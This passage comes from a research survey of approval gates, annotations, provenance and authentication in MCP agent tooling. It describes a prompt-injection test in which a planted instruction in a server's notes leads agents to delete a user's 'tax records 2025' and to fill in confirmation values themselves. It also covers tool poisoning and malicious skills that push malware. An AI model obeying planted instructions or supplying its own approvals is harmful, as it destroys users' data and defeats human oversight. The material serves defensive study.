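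The program that flagged the tools is a bigger source of uncertainty. In 40 repositories whose tools the researchers listed in full, it missed 83% of the destructive ones. The estimates in the table correct for this, but the correction depends on those 40 repositories, so the 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 43% to 88%. The total for the first two rows is 90%, with a much narrower interval of 82% to 95%.

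So few servers use elicitation that the researchers read them all. Of the 1,000 repositories, 19 have at least one tool that asks by default before a destructive action, and together they have 168 of these tools. Most of the 168 can still run without a person's answer when the host can't relay the question: 30 run anyway, and 100 accept a confirmation value from the model instead. The other 38 refuse to run.

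### How often hosts ask

To study hosts, Yao and colleagues chose 25 applications and 16 software development kits (SDKs), favouring the projects with the most stars. An AI coding agent traced how each host's code handles an ordinary MCP call after a fresh installation. A second agent, from a different vendor, traced 20 of the hosts, and its results matched the first agent's for all 20.

Yao and colleagues passed a host only if its default settings made the call wait for a human decision, while Majeed and colleagues had checked only whether the code contained an approval step. The two tests can give different results. For example, the desktop application 5ire has an approval prompt, but Yao and colleagues found no approval step in its default setup. The two teams may have read different versions.

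Seven hosts, including the code editor VS Code and Google's Gemini CLI, prompt before ordinary calls. OpenAI's Codex CLI uses tool annotations to decide whether to prompt, and Qwen Code uses a classifier. The other 32 hosts, including all 16 SDKs, have no approval step by default. Developers use SDKs to build their own products, and 12 of the 16 offer an approval option or a place to add one, so those products may still prompt. The finished applications are therefore more informative, and 16 of those 25 (64%) have no approval step by default.

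Only six of the 32 hosts without an approval step show a server's questions to the user by default. On the other 26, a server that goes ahead when it can't ask the user will run an ordinary destructive call without anyone's approval.

Yao and colleagues also ran seven hosts against a test server that deleted notes from a list. The coding agent opencode and four SDKs deleted a note without asking the user. Codex CLI and another coding agent, Crush, showed a dialog before the call reached the server. The results matched the predictions made from reading the source code, except that the released version of opencode didn't yet support elicitation.

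In another test, the user asked the agent to delete one note, and the server's list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete another, titled "tax records 2025". With four of five low-cost models, the agent deleted the second note in 479 of 960 runs; with the fifth, it never did. When the server required a confirmation value that the planted text didn't mention, the models supplied it anyway in 127 of 169 attempts. This supports the decision not to count such values as human approval.

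### Combining hosts and servers

Yao and colleagues then paired each of the 269 destructive tools with every host and worked out what would happen by default. The results for the 25 applications were:

| Outcome | Share of pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Host prompts the user | 31.9% |
| Server asks the user, through the host or another channel | 2.9% |
| Server refuses | 0.4% |
| Host's classifier decides | 3.9% |
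| Call runs without approval | 60.7% |

Servers therefore do very little to reduce the share of pairs that run without approval. If no server asked or refused, that share would be about 64%. Including SDKs raises the share to 74.9%.

The choice of hosts matters much more. Adding seven closed applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, to the other 25 lowers the unapproved share for applications from 60.7% to 47.5%. If none of the pairs with those seven counted as unapproved, the share would be 47.4% (60.7% × 25/32), so almost none of them can have counted. But the researchers relied on documentation for these products, and their method doesn't count a call as unapproved when a classifier makes the decision. A person may therefore see fewer of these calls than the 47.5% figure implies.

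The researchers also calculated what would happen if everyone changed one default:

| Change | Runs without approval | Server refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% |
| Every host prompts unless the tool is labelled read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person approves | 0% | 71.0% |

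The refusal column includes cases in which the host had also prompted, which is why it starts at 0.7% and not 0.4%.

Better host support for elicitation would achieve little because so few servers use it. Requiring every server to refuse destructive calls it can't confirm with the user would break most host-server pairs, since most hosts can't relay the question. Servers would refuse some calls that the user had already approved in the host, because they can't detect that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest letting hosts declare that they obtain human approval, though a server couldn't verify the declaration.

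Changing the hosts' defaults is the most effective option, but it would add many prompts. Among flagged tools that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs in which the user gets a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Many people approve frequent prompts without reviewing them closely, so the real improvement would be smaller than the fall from 60.7% to 5.4% suggests.

### What a label can and cannot do

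The 5.4% depends on tool annotations. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has four that describe a tool's behaviour: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. Annotations are optional so that servers are easier to write, according to a March 2026 post from the MCP project. If a developer leaves them all out, the specification treats the tool as one that makes changes, may be destructive, isn't safe to repeat and reaches outside systems.

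It makes sense for a host to treat an unlabeled tool as destructive, because it can't tell from the missing label whether the tool is harmless. A needless prompt before a search does much less harm than a deletion without a prompt, which may lose the user's data.

A server can also mark a tool as read-only when it deletes files, so the specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the documentation for the C# developer kit, goes further and tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on labels from untrusted servers. The main danger is a false "read-only" label that removes the prompt, because the employee then has no chance to refuse. A false "destructive" label wastes the employee's time with an unnecessary prompt.

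When the MCP project first discussed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use information that it couldn't trust. The project chose to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. In 39 of the 41 hosts that Yao and colleagues studied, a "destructive" label makes no difference to an ordinary call.

A label can also mislead when the developer chose it honestly. The MCP project contrasts destructive changes with additive ones and advises developers to mark additive tools as non-destructive. Sending an email adds a message and deletes nothing, so the email server's developer could reasonably label the tool non-destructive. A host that followed the third rule in the table above would then send the confidential document without asking a person.

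Codex CLI's rule would catch this. If a tool can make changes but is labelled non-destructive, the rule skips the prompt only when the tool is also labelled as not reaching outside systems. Another solution, which Yao and colleagues suggest, is to skip the prompt only for tools labelled read-only. Both rules still rely on the server's labels being honest, which the study assumes throughout.

### How many tools carry labels

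Several researchers have counted annotations by connecting to servers and reading their tool lists. Their results vary widely:

| Sample | Tools | Tools with no annotations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random draw of locally run servers | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Curated set of reference and popular servers | 200 | 41.5% |
| Reachable remote servers | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same remote servers, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |

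The first two rows come from *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026). Afsar drew a random sample of 400 servers that run on the user's own machine and come from npm, a public store of JavaScript packages. Afsar tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying credentials, and only 195 responded properly.

Of the 24 servers in the curated set, 16 responded. Afsar attributes the set's lower rate to the reference servers, whose developers tend to add annotations. He therefore warns against using 41.5% as a rate for MCP servers in general.

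The direction of this effect is plausible, but the size of the gap, 17.3 percentage points, is uncertain. Of the 194 servers in the random draw that offered tools, 72 had annotations on all of their tools and 122 had them on none. The 2,766 tools therefore reflect only 194 developer decisions. One server offered 300 tools, so its developer's choice alone could move the result by about 11 points. The curated figure is based on only 16 servers.

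Samples of popular servers don't always show higher annotation rates. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools from 100 servers selected by GitHub stars, leaving 82.5% without any. They searched for known vulnerabilities in February 2026, so their tool data may be several months older than Afsar's.

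Trofimov and Novikov (2026) report the census of remote servers in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*. They took a snapshot of the official registry on 27 July 2026 and requested the tool list from all 9,234 servers with a remote address. They received tools from 4,838.

One publisher, pipeworx-io, ran 1,274 of those servers and supplied 45.0% of the tools, all of which had all four annotations. Excluding its tools raises the share without annotations from 26.0% to 47.2%. The 26.0% figure is correct for the tools reachable that day, but 47.2% is a better guide to what other publishers do.

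Trofimov and Novikov also kept an explicit "false" separate from an omitted field. Setting the destructive hint to "false" declares that the tool is not destructive. If the developer omits the hint and doesn't mark the tool as read-only, the specification's default is that the tool may be destructive. Counting an omitted hint as "false" would therefore reverse its meaning.

At least 29.1% of the tools count as possibly destructive, because 3.1% are explicitly labelled as destructive and another 26.0% have no annotations. A reader who counted only the labelled tools could wrongly conclude that about 97% are safe. Excluding the largest publisher raises the total to at least 50.4%. Both totals measure what hosts should assume about the tools, and many of the unlabelled ones may be harmless.

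### Why the two rates cannot simply be multiplied

It is tempting to combine a rate for hosts with a rate for servers by multiplying them. Suppose an imaginary group of firms makes 100 destructive calls. Sixty go through hosts that don't prompt, and 50 go to servers that don't ask. If the choice of host had nothing to do with the choice of server, 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the calls would run without anyone being asked. The same two rates are compatible with very different results:

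| How firms combine hosts and servers | Calls with no prompt and no question |
| --- | --- |
| Choices are unrelated | 30 |
| All 50 calls to servers that ask go through hosts that don't prompt | 10 |
| All 40 calls through hosts that prompt go to servers that ask | 50 |

Both kinds of dependence are plausible. A developer who writes a server for one particular host may leave out the approval step because that host already prompts, which would push the result towards 10. A cautious firm may choose both a host that prompts and servers that ask, while a less careful firm chooses neither, which would push the result towards 50.

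With elicitation, a server relies on the host to relay its question to the person. If none of the hosts without a prompt can relay a question, and the servers go ahead when they can't ask, all 60 calls run without approval.

How people combine hosts and servers matters less at the rates Yao and colleagues found, because server-side confirmation is so rare. If 64% of calls went through applications with no approval step and 90% went to tools with no server-side confirmation, between 54% and 64% of calls would have neither.

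Weighting each host by its number of users could change the result a great deal, because Yao and colleagues gave every host equal weight. They also studied only default settings, so their result doesn't reflect users who turn approval prompts on or off.

### Counting real calls

The best way to settle the question would be to randomly sample the destructive calls that agents actually make, across open and closed hosts. For each call, researchers would need to know whether the host showed a prompt, whether the server sent a question, whether the host displayed that question, and whether the answer came from a person, a saved rule or a classifier.

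The server's logs can't show whether the host asked a person for approval, and the host's logs may not show an approval that the server collected on a separate web page. Researchers would have to match the two sets of logs, perhaps with MCP's optional trace keys.

As a smaller step, Anthropic could use data it already has to publish how often a human was involved in the roughly 8,000 irreversible calls in its usage study. This would give the first estimate weighted by real use, but it would cover only one company's model and would count looser forms of involvement than approving the call.

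## Whether a tool's origin, version and caller can be established

An auditor who has matched the host's log with the server's log still needs to know which code ran and who requested it. Suppose the firm's log shows that the send tool on its email server ran at 10:04 on Tuesday. The auditor can't identify the code from the tool's name, because the developer can replace the code and keep the name. If the server accepts requests from anyone, the auditor also can't tell from the server's log who made this request.

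By August 2026, about one in six servers in the official MCP registry had changed their description or destination between versions while keeping the same identifiers. A separate survey found that two in five live remote servers require no credentials from callers. Nobody appears to have published the share of tools with a signature that an outsider can verify, which would be the most direct measure of provenance.

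### What a name in a log can prove

If the email server is a package that runs on the firm's own machine, the firm can pin it, which means setting the host to use one exact version, and record a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the package's contents. After the complaint, the auditor can download that version, check that its hash matches and read the code that sent the document. If the host is instead set to fetch the newest version each time, the name in the log could refer to any release up to that Tuesday.

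An auditor can check much less on a remote server. The host only sends requests to a web address and gets answers, and the developer can replace the program behind that address without changing the address, the server's name or its version number. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that the protocol has no built-in integrity check for tool definitions and that current clients don't alert users when a definition changes. If the developer added a feature that attaches the newest file in a shared folder, a log with only the tool's name wouldn't show the change, and the auditor could wrongly blame the model for the attachment.

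Without credentials, a server has to judge who is calling from whatever else arrives with the request. A client may state its name, but any program can send any name. The network address may lead back to a firm's office, but dozens of people and agents could share that address. This is less of a problem for a server on an employee's own machine, because the host application starts the server and outsiders can't normally reach it.

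### How often registry entries change

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) provides the most complete count of drift. In August 2026, Kraishan copied the whole official registry, which held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. Each record can contain a short description, the packages to install and any remote addresses. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared each version with the next, making 37,160 comparisons. A change counted as silent if the meaning or destination changed but the identifiers stayed the same.

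| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 | Share of all 21,643 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any change to description, packages or addresses | 4,547 | 51.1% | 21.0% |
| At least one silent change | 3,612 | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| Remote address moved to a different hostname | 370 | 4.2% | 1.7% |

The other 12,743 servers had only one version, so there was nothing to compare. Some may still have changed, since a developer can update the program behind a remote address without publishing anything in the registry.

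Most silent changes are probably less alarming than they sound. About 90% of the servers with a silent change had a rewritten description, which the registry limits to 100 characters (Bharti, 2026, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*), so many of the changes could be minor rewording. When the model chooses a tool, it reads a longer description in the server's tool list, and none of the 72,606 records contains that description. The registry also doesn't version tool definitions. If the email server's developer changed what the send tool accepts or does, the registry would show at most that a new version existed.

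The 370 servers that moved are more worrying, because requests meant for one operator's machine may now reach another's. The 4.2% rate understates how often servers with a remote address move, because its denominator includes servers without one.

Kraishan thinks most of the 370 redirects were routine migrations. A developer who outgrows a free hosting service or renames a product has to change the address. An attacker who had taken over the publisher's account could make the same change, and nobody can tell the two apart from the registry entry. There could also have been more takeovers than redirects, because an attacker who already controlled the server could replace its code without moving it.

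Kraishan also reports that, among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, and infers that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed. This inference seems too strong. If the time is measured from first publication, as seems likely, many of these changes could be corrections that developers made the same day, before most users installed the servers.

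Bharti found less change in the same registry. Across 120 snapshots from 30 April to 28 July 2026, covering 19,099 servers, 11.9% of entries changed in any way within 30 days and 3.3% had a change to their description. Of the servers that appeared in enough snapshots, three quarters never changed, while the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. Kraishan's rates are higher partly because they cover only servers with several versions, over periods of up to eleven months.

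Because the same servers kept changing, extrapolating from the daily rate of change overestimates how many registry entries go out of date. The median daily rate was 1.465%. If each change affected a different server, the share changed after 30 days would be 1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰, or 35.8%. The measured share was a third of that. If the firm approved its email server a month before the leak, the server's registry entry had probably stayed the same.

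The firm still couldn't assume so, and watching only servers with a history of changes would not help much. An auditor who had time to recheck 5% of servers, and started with those that had changed most often, would catch only about 20% of the previously seen servers that later changed their descriptions. Bharti recommends storing a hash of the approved text, reviewing the server whenever the hash changes, and periodically checking the whole registry.

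Drift may also be an easily checked sign of other problems. Servers with silent drift had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding from Kraishan's security scanner, although many of the scanner's findings were false alarms. Kraishan suggests that a less mature development process explains both the drift and the findings.

### Changes that a version number doesn't show

Neither Kraishan nor Bharti observed live tool lists. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents cope with changing servers, partly fills this gap. Developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1% by the latest versions of the servers it covers. A firm that approved the original list would therefore have outdated descriptions of more than half the tools.

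Pinning a tool's version doesn't guarantee that its behaviour stays the same. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, recorded how 59 tools from 16 published servers responded to test inputs, then repeated the inputs eleven times over eleven weeks. They removed details that naturally vary, such as timestamps. Seven of the 59 tools responded differently from their recorded responses even though their versions were pinned, three of them after the same versions were reinstalled.

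The code of those seven tools may not have changed. A tool may depend on an outside service that changed, and reinstalling a server may bring in newer versions of its components. Either way, an auditor who reruns the pinned email server weeks later may not reproduce what happened on the day of the leak. Some servers won't run at all. In Afsar's random sample, failure to start was the main reason for excluding a server, nearly three times as common as a missing credential.

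Chen and colleagues propose using such responses to identify tools. A host would store a trusted tool's responses to a set of test inputs, then repeat some of the inputs before using the tool again. In a trial with 16 agent tasks, this reduced the number corrupted by substituted tools from 15 to nine. The method helps against a substitute that copies a trusted tool's name and description, which a check of the text alone would miss. But an email tool that sent the right message, reported success and also sent a copy to a stranger would pass. Testing a tool that sends real emails may also be impractical.

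### Descriptions that don't match the code

Even when the auditor knows which version of a tool ran, its description may not accurately describe what the tool did. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python.

Their program gathered the code behind each tool, including the functions it called, and gave it to a language model along with the tool's description. The model judged separately whether the code and description were consistent and whether they were inconsistent. If the answers conflicted, the program used a third prompt to decide. On a hand-labelled set of real tools, asking only whether the code and description were consistent found just 47% of the mismatches, while asking whether they were inconsistent found all of them but raised many false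 alarms.

The program found mismatches in 1,907 tools (9.93%) and in at least one tool on 775 servers (35.0%). The rate for servers is much higher partly because the average server had nearly nine tools. Another 2,170 tools had no description to compare, so the rate among tools that could be checked was 11.2%. The researchers reviewed 200 flagged tools and 200 that had passed, and found eight false alarms and five missed mismatches. If those error rates hold for all the checked tools, about 13% of them have a mismatch.

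Many mismatches are failures of reliability rather than hidden behaviour. The most common kind, at 35.4%, was a description that promised something the code didn't do. In one case, a tool described as providing weather forecasts looked up exchange rates. Shi and colleagues point out that developers can cause mismatches by accident, for example by updating the code but not the description. Just 183 servers accounted for 60.3% of the affected tools, perhaps because their developers reused the same templates.

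The 24.8% of mismatches that involve undeclared side effects matter more to an auditor. In roughly 470 tools, or 2.5% of the full set, the code did something undeclared, such as altering stored data or sending information elsewhere. If the firm's customer-lookup tool also sent every query to an analytics company, the firm's log would show only a lookup. The auditor could wrongly conclude from a complete and unaltered log that the data never left the firm.

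### What skill registries check

At first, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish on the skill registry ClawHub, The Hacker News (2026) reported. According to the security company Snyk, a skill needed only a single instruction file, and there was no code signing or security review.

In early 2026, Koi (2026), another security company, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and identified 341 as malicious, attributing 335 of them to what appeared to be a single campaign. Many told users to install a "prerequisite" program that was malware for stealing passwords and other data. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but the registry had grown past 10,700, so the malicious share had fallen from 11.9% to under 8%. Koi sells protection against such threats, but it published the names of the original 341 skills so others could check its findings.

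These counts measure malware rather than missing provenance, but they show how little an account name establishes. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent skills, describes a larger count of 1,184 malicious skills from 12 publisher accounts, one of which had published 677. The accounts helped link the skills to one another, but a week-old account is poor evidence of who was behind them.

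ClawHub has since added several checks. OpenClaw's *Publishing* gives the current release rules, and OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes the scans. Koc and colleagues documented the signing plan as it stood on 31 May 2026.

| Auditor's question | ClawHub's check | Remaining gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who published the skill? | The publisher's access token must be valid for the named owner | The owner may be an account that reveals little about a real person |
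| Which source code did the release come from? | Publishers of plugin packages can link releases to a specific GitHub workflow | The rules describe no equivalent for skills |
| Does the release look harmful? | Automated checks must finish before the public can install it | OpenClaw warns that a pass is no guarantee, and scanners often disagree |
| Is the installed copy the one that ClawHub checked? | Signing was "proposed, not yet implemented" in May | The current publishing rules describe no signing step for skills |

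Knowing who published a skill doesn't establish what it does. Koc and colleagues describe a skill for controlling Roku televisions that came from a known OpenClaw maintainer. The registry still rated the skill suspicious because it included poorly disclosed ways to issue commands through the messaging service Telegram.

The chipmaker NVIDIA has started signing the skills it publishes and describes the work as "publicly experimenting". According to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, the signature covers the whole skill directory, including scripts and reference files, so a user can confirm that the skill is the one NVIDIA reviewed and hasn't changed since it was signed. NVIDIA distinguishes this check from scanning, which looks for unsafe content. It also observes that many registries can identify an uploader but far fewer let users verify the skill itself, though it gives no figures.

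No researcher appears to have counted signed skills or signed MCP servers. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes that servers publish a signed document for hosts to check before connecting, and notes that today's public servers don't publish one. That is expected because the format is newly proposed, and some servers' packages may still be signed in another way.

No one seems to have counted the hosts that pin their servers or skills to exact versions, either. The closest figure is Kraishan's finding that 2.96% of 14,353 scanned servers had an unpinned or unverified dependency. That figure covers the components inside a server, not the version of the server that a firm runs. The scanner also looked mainly for dependencies without any version limit, so the other 97% of servers may still have dependencies that aren't pinned to exact versions.

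### Authentication on live remote servers

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how remote servers recognise their callers. The researchers used two search engines that index internet-connected machines to find 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one the protocol's opening message and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid MCP reply. A manual review of 100 of these found one false positive.

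Some servers used OAuth, a standard that lets a user log in and grant an application limited access. Others used a fixed token or key, which works like a shared password.

| Authentication | Share of servers | What the server's log could establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.55% | The network address and the client's stated name |
| Fixed token or API key | 29.00% | That the caller had the key; which person it was, only if each has their own |
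| OAuth | 30.45% | Which user account authorised the client |

The 40.55% probably overstates the problem for servers that handle real work. The researchers examined a random sample of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One exposed more than 5,000 records from a company's internal customer database, which its operator had mistakenly put online without authentication. If the firm's own customer database were open like this, its log could mix strangers' queries with those of the firm's agent, and the auditor might have no reliable way to tell them apart.

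The survey also counted addresses rather than distinct services. When Zhou and colleagues examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers more closely, they discarded 387 as duplicates, such as several addresses for one deployment. They don't report how many of the open servers were duplicates, so counting each service once could raise or lower the 40.55%. The search engines would also miss servers on private company networks.

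OAuth doesn't guarantee a reliable record of the caller. Zhou and colleagues fully tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one security flaw in each. Many of the flaws could lead to leaked information or a stolen account. If someone took over an employee's account, the server would log the intruder's calls under the employee's name. However, the 119 are fewer than 5% of the OAuth servers, and the researchers had to exclude 316 with strict enterprise access controls, which may be better protected.

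For *Exposed by Design* (2026), Padilla searched eleven sources in July 2026, confirmed 640 servers over four runs and tested 414. Of those tested, 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth, but a server without OAuth may still require a key. The only run that counted servers requiring no credentials at all found 106 among 464 (22.8%).

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Servers without OAuth | 69.5% of 7,973 | 91.8% of 414 |
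| Servers without any required credential | 40.6% of 7,973 | 22.8% of 464 |

Padilla's method explains part of the difference. Padilla counted a server as confirmed only if it answered the opening message successfully, which excluded servers that demanded a login at that point. This raises the share without OAuth. It should also raise the share without any credential, but Padilla's figure for that is lower, so the two samples must differ in other ways. The relevant rates for an auditor who needs to identify callers are 22.8% and 40.6%, but neither comes from a random sample of the servers that firms use.

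Of the 464 servers in that run, 193 (41.6%) were missing from the next run three days later. If the firm's email server had disappeared between the leak and the complaint, the firm might have no way to obtain the server's log. But some of the 193 may only have failed to respond in time. *MCPEvol-Bench* recorded a much slower decline, from 72.7% of its remote servers working in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth.

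### Forwarded credentials

Authentication can also cause an audit trail to record the wrong caller. When the host calls the email server on the employee's behalf, it may present a token showing that the employee authorised the connection. The server should then use a separate credential for its own requests to the mail provider, but some servers reuse the caller's token. Kraishan explains that the next service's audit trail then attributes the server's actions to the original token holder.

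Suppose the employee asks the agent to send one report, and a bug in the email server causes the server to send a second email with a confidential attachment. If the server forwards the employee's token, the mail provider's log shows two emails from the employee. An auditor with only that log could blame the employee for the second email, which they neither requested nor saw.

If the server uses only its own account, the opposite error occurs and the provider's log doesn't show the employee, which is the problem Tallam describes. A record that names both the user and the server acting for them would avoid both errors. The host's log could also expose the forwarding problem, since it would contain a request for the first email but not for the second.

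Kraishan's scanner found signs of forwarding in 98 of 14,353 servers, or 0.68%. The true rate could be higher. Kraishan checked 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing and found two real problems, both cases of forwarding.

MCP's June 2025 revision added a partial defence by requiring servers to check that a token was intended for them, according to Zhou and colleagues. If the mail provider made the same check, it would reject a token that the employee had received for the email server. The check would not help if the employee had given the server one of the mail provider's own tokens.

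Chains of authorisation are common even without forwarding. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 (68%) connected to another service with the user's permission. Such a server can avoid the misattribution by obtaining a separate token for the second service. The auditor then has to link two authorisations, often using records held by different companies.

### Signing in older package registries

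In older package registries, a package's code could also change while its name stayed the same. Kraishan compares MCP with npm (JavaScript), PyPI (Python) and Maven (Java). Attackers have repeatedly exploited this weakness, for example by taking over a maintainer's account and publishing a malicious release under a trusted name. Package registries responded with versions that nobody can alter, provenance attestations (verifiable statements about where a package came from) and warnings about withdrawn releases.

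The official MCP registry already verifies publishers and prevents changes to each version's metadata. Kraishan wants it to store tool definitions as well, and to treat a new hostname as a change that needs the user's consent. Until then, hosts could save the hostname and package hash when a user first installs a server, and warn the user if either changes.

The comparison may overstate how well the older registries do. They offer attestations, but most publishers may not use them, and Kraishan gives no adoption rates. Version numbers were not fully reliable there either. Earlier research on Maven, which Kraishan cites, found that new releases broke existing interfaces regardless of what their version numbers indicated.

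*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) explains that a signature authenticates a release's provenance but does not guarantee what the code does with the data it receives. If the release contains a hidden routine or a compromised dependency, the signature also covers that. A signature on one of the malicious ClawHub skills would have covered the instruction to install the "prerequisite", but not the program that the user then downloaded from elsewhere.

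A signature on harmful code still helps establish accountability. If the email server contained a hidden routine that attached confidential files, a valid signature would link that exact release to the publisher's key. The publisher could claim that someone had stolen the key, but the firm would no longer have to prove which code it had received.

Signing helps much less with remote servers than with downloaded packages, because a firm can't inspect the program behind a web address. It can save the hostname and a hash of the tool list to detect a redirect or a new tool description, but both would stay the same if the developer changed only the code. Remote addresses appear in 35.9% of the registry's version records, so methods from older package registries can't cover every tool.

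### What would settle how much provenance is missing

The most important figure is the share of real tool calls for which an investigator could later identify both the code and the caller. Researchers could estimate it from the same kind of sample needed to measure how often people approve real calls. For each call, they would check whether the records contain an exact version or hash, whether the matching code is still available, whether a signature connects it to a publisher, and whether the server's credentials identify one user. They should report these results separately, because if a signed package is called through a shared key, an investigator could identify the code but not the employee.

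Researchers could do smaller studies with public data. Majeed and colleagues found that most open-source hosts keep their server settings in a file, so a search of public settings files could show how often people pin an exact version. Repeating Trofimov and Novikov's July census of remote servers could show how many had changed their tools without publishing a new version in the registry.

The 370 redirected servers are few enough to check by hand. Domain records and developers' announcements could show whether the old and new hostnames belonged to the same party. This would replace Kraishan's assumption about routine migrations with a measured rate.

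Skill registries could publish the number of signed releases and the share of installations where the host verified the signature. The second number matters because a host that ignores signatures could install a substituted skill without warning. An auditor could detect the substitution later only if the firm had kept a copy of the skill that ran.

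## How far the published rates depend on the instrument and the sample

A security scanner flagged command injection, a flaw that can let an outsider run commands on a server's machine, in 1.06% of the MCP servers that Kraishan examined. After Kraishan checked a sample of these findings by hand, the estimate fell to 0.18%. Most counts of logs, approval gates and provenance checks also come from a program or a language model that classifies code, and its mistakes change the rate. The rate also depends on which projects are included and on whether a popular project counts the same as one that nobody uses.

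Plausible detector errors are too small to explain the gap between how many open-source hosts have logging and how many have approval steps. Rates of risky agent skills are much less stable. Scans of the ClawHub registry in 2026 yield rates from below 1% to above 50%, depending on the scanner and how researchers combine the results.

### False alarms in the registry census

Kraishan's scanner looked for eight classes of flaw and reported findings in seven. Kraishan drew 42 findings from each of the seven, 294 in all, and judged 165 of them real, a pooled precision of 0.56. Another 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing brought the hand labels to 414. Precision varied widely between classes:

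| Flaw | Servers flagged, of 14,353 | Observed rate | Real findings, of 42 | Corrected rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthenticated exposure to the network | 1,373 | 9.57% | 30 (0.71) | 6.83% |
| Unpinned dependency | 425 | 2.96% | 39 (0.93) | 2.75% |
| Command injection | 152 | 1.06% | 7 (0.17) | 0.18% |
| Forwarding a caller's credentials | 98 | 0.68% | 33 (0.79) | 0.54% |

The scanner works best when a short piece of text is enough to identify a problem, such as a dependency listed without a version limit. A suspicious string is a command injection flaw only if it can reach a command line, and the scanner can't determine that by searching for text patterns.

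Kraishan corrects each rate by multiplying it by the precision for that class of flaw. The precision for command injection is 7/42, so its rate falls from 1.06% (152 of 14,353 servers) to 0.18%, or about 25 servers. Unauthenticated exposure falls only from 9.57% to 6.83%. Credential forwarding, which can put the wrong caller in an audit trail, has a lower uncorrected rate than command injection but a corrected rate three times as high.

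The pooled precision of 0.56 would be a poor substitute for the class-specific figures. It weights every class equally, but unauthenticated exposure accounts for more than half of the flags when each server counts once per class. Weighted by the number of servers flagged, precision is about 0.68. Using 0.56 for every class would put command injection at 0.59%, more than three times the class-specific estimate.

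Kraishan describes the corrected rates as lower bounds because the method removes false alarms but does not account for flaws the scanner missed. The rates are also low because precision is measured per finding, while the rate is counted per server. A server with three command injection findings, each with an independent one-in-six chance of being real, has a 42% chance of having at least one real finding.

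The missed flaws may matter more than Kraishan suggests. Two of the 120 unflagged files (1.7%) contained a real problem. The scanner read 248,817 files, so if the 120 were typical, it missed problems in about 4,000 files, nearly as many as the 4,719 findings it reported. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only two cases, and its 95% interval runs from about 1,200 files to more than 14,000.

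Kraishan labelled the findings alone, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed. He worked from written rules and counted undecidable cases as false alarms, which lowers the corrected rates. With only 42 findings per class, a few different judgements could change a rate substantially. If a second reader had accepted seven of the 35 command injection findings that Kraishan rejected, the corrected rate would have doubled to 0.35%.

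Multiplying by precision can't correct a rate of zero. The scanner found no tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions to the model, and Kraishan gives an upper limit of 0.027% of servers. That limit allows for chance but assumes the scanner would have recognised any poisoning, and Kraishan acknowledges that it would have missed disguised instructions. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines language models that check the work of transaction agents, concludes that when a detector misses most problems, a result of zero can't limit the true rate without independent human data.

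### Errors in both directions

To correct for misses as well as false alarms, researchers need two figures. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of real cases that the detector finds. Specificity (Sp) is the share of negative cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. Let π be the true share of hosts with an approval gate and p the share that the classifier reports. The reported share combines the real gates that it found with the gates that it reported by mistake:

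p = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Solving for the true share gives

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a standard correction in epidemiology since 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for rates that rest on a language model's judgements, as the host figures from Majeed and colleagues do. They report accuracy but not sensitivity and specificity for each control, so the following calculation assumes that both are 95%:

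| Control | Reported rate | Calculation | Corrected rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval gate | 37.2% | (0.372 − 0.05) / 0.90 | 35.8% |
| Logging | 90.8% | (0.908 − 0.05) / 0.90 | 95.3% |

Correcting the rates moves them apart because equal error rates pull every reported figure towards 50%. The gap between logging and approval is about 60 percentage points after correction, compared with 54 in the published figures, so errors of this kind would have hidden part of it.

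The classifier's errors may run mostly in one direction. For example, its 20-file limit may have hidden some approval dialogs. If it found only 80% of the gates and had a specificity of 98%, the true share of hosts with a gate would be 45.1%, still less than half.

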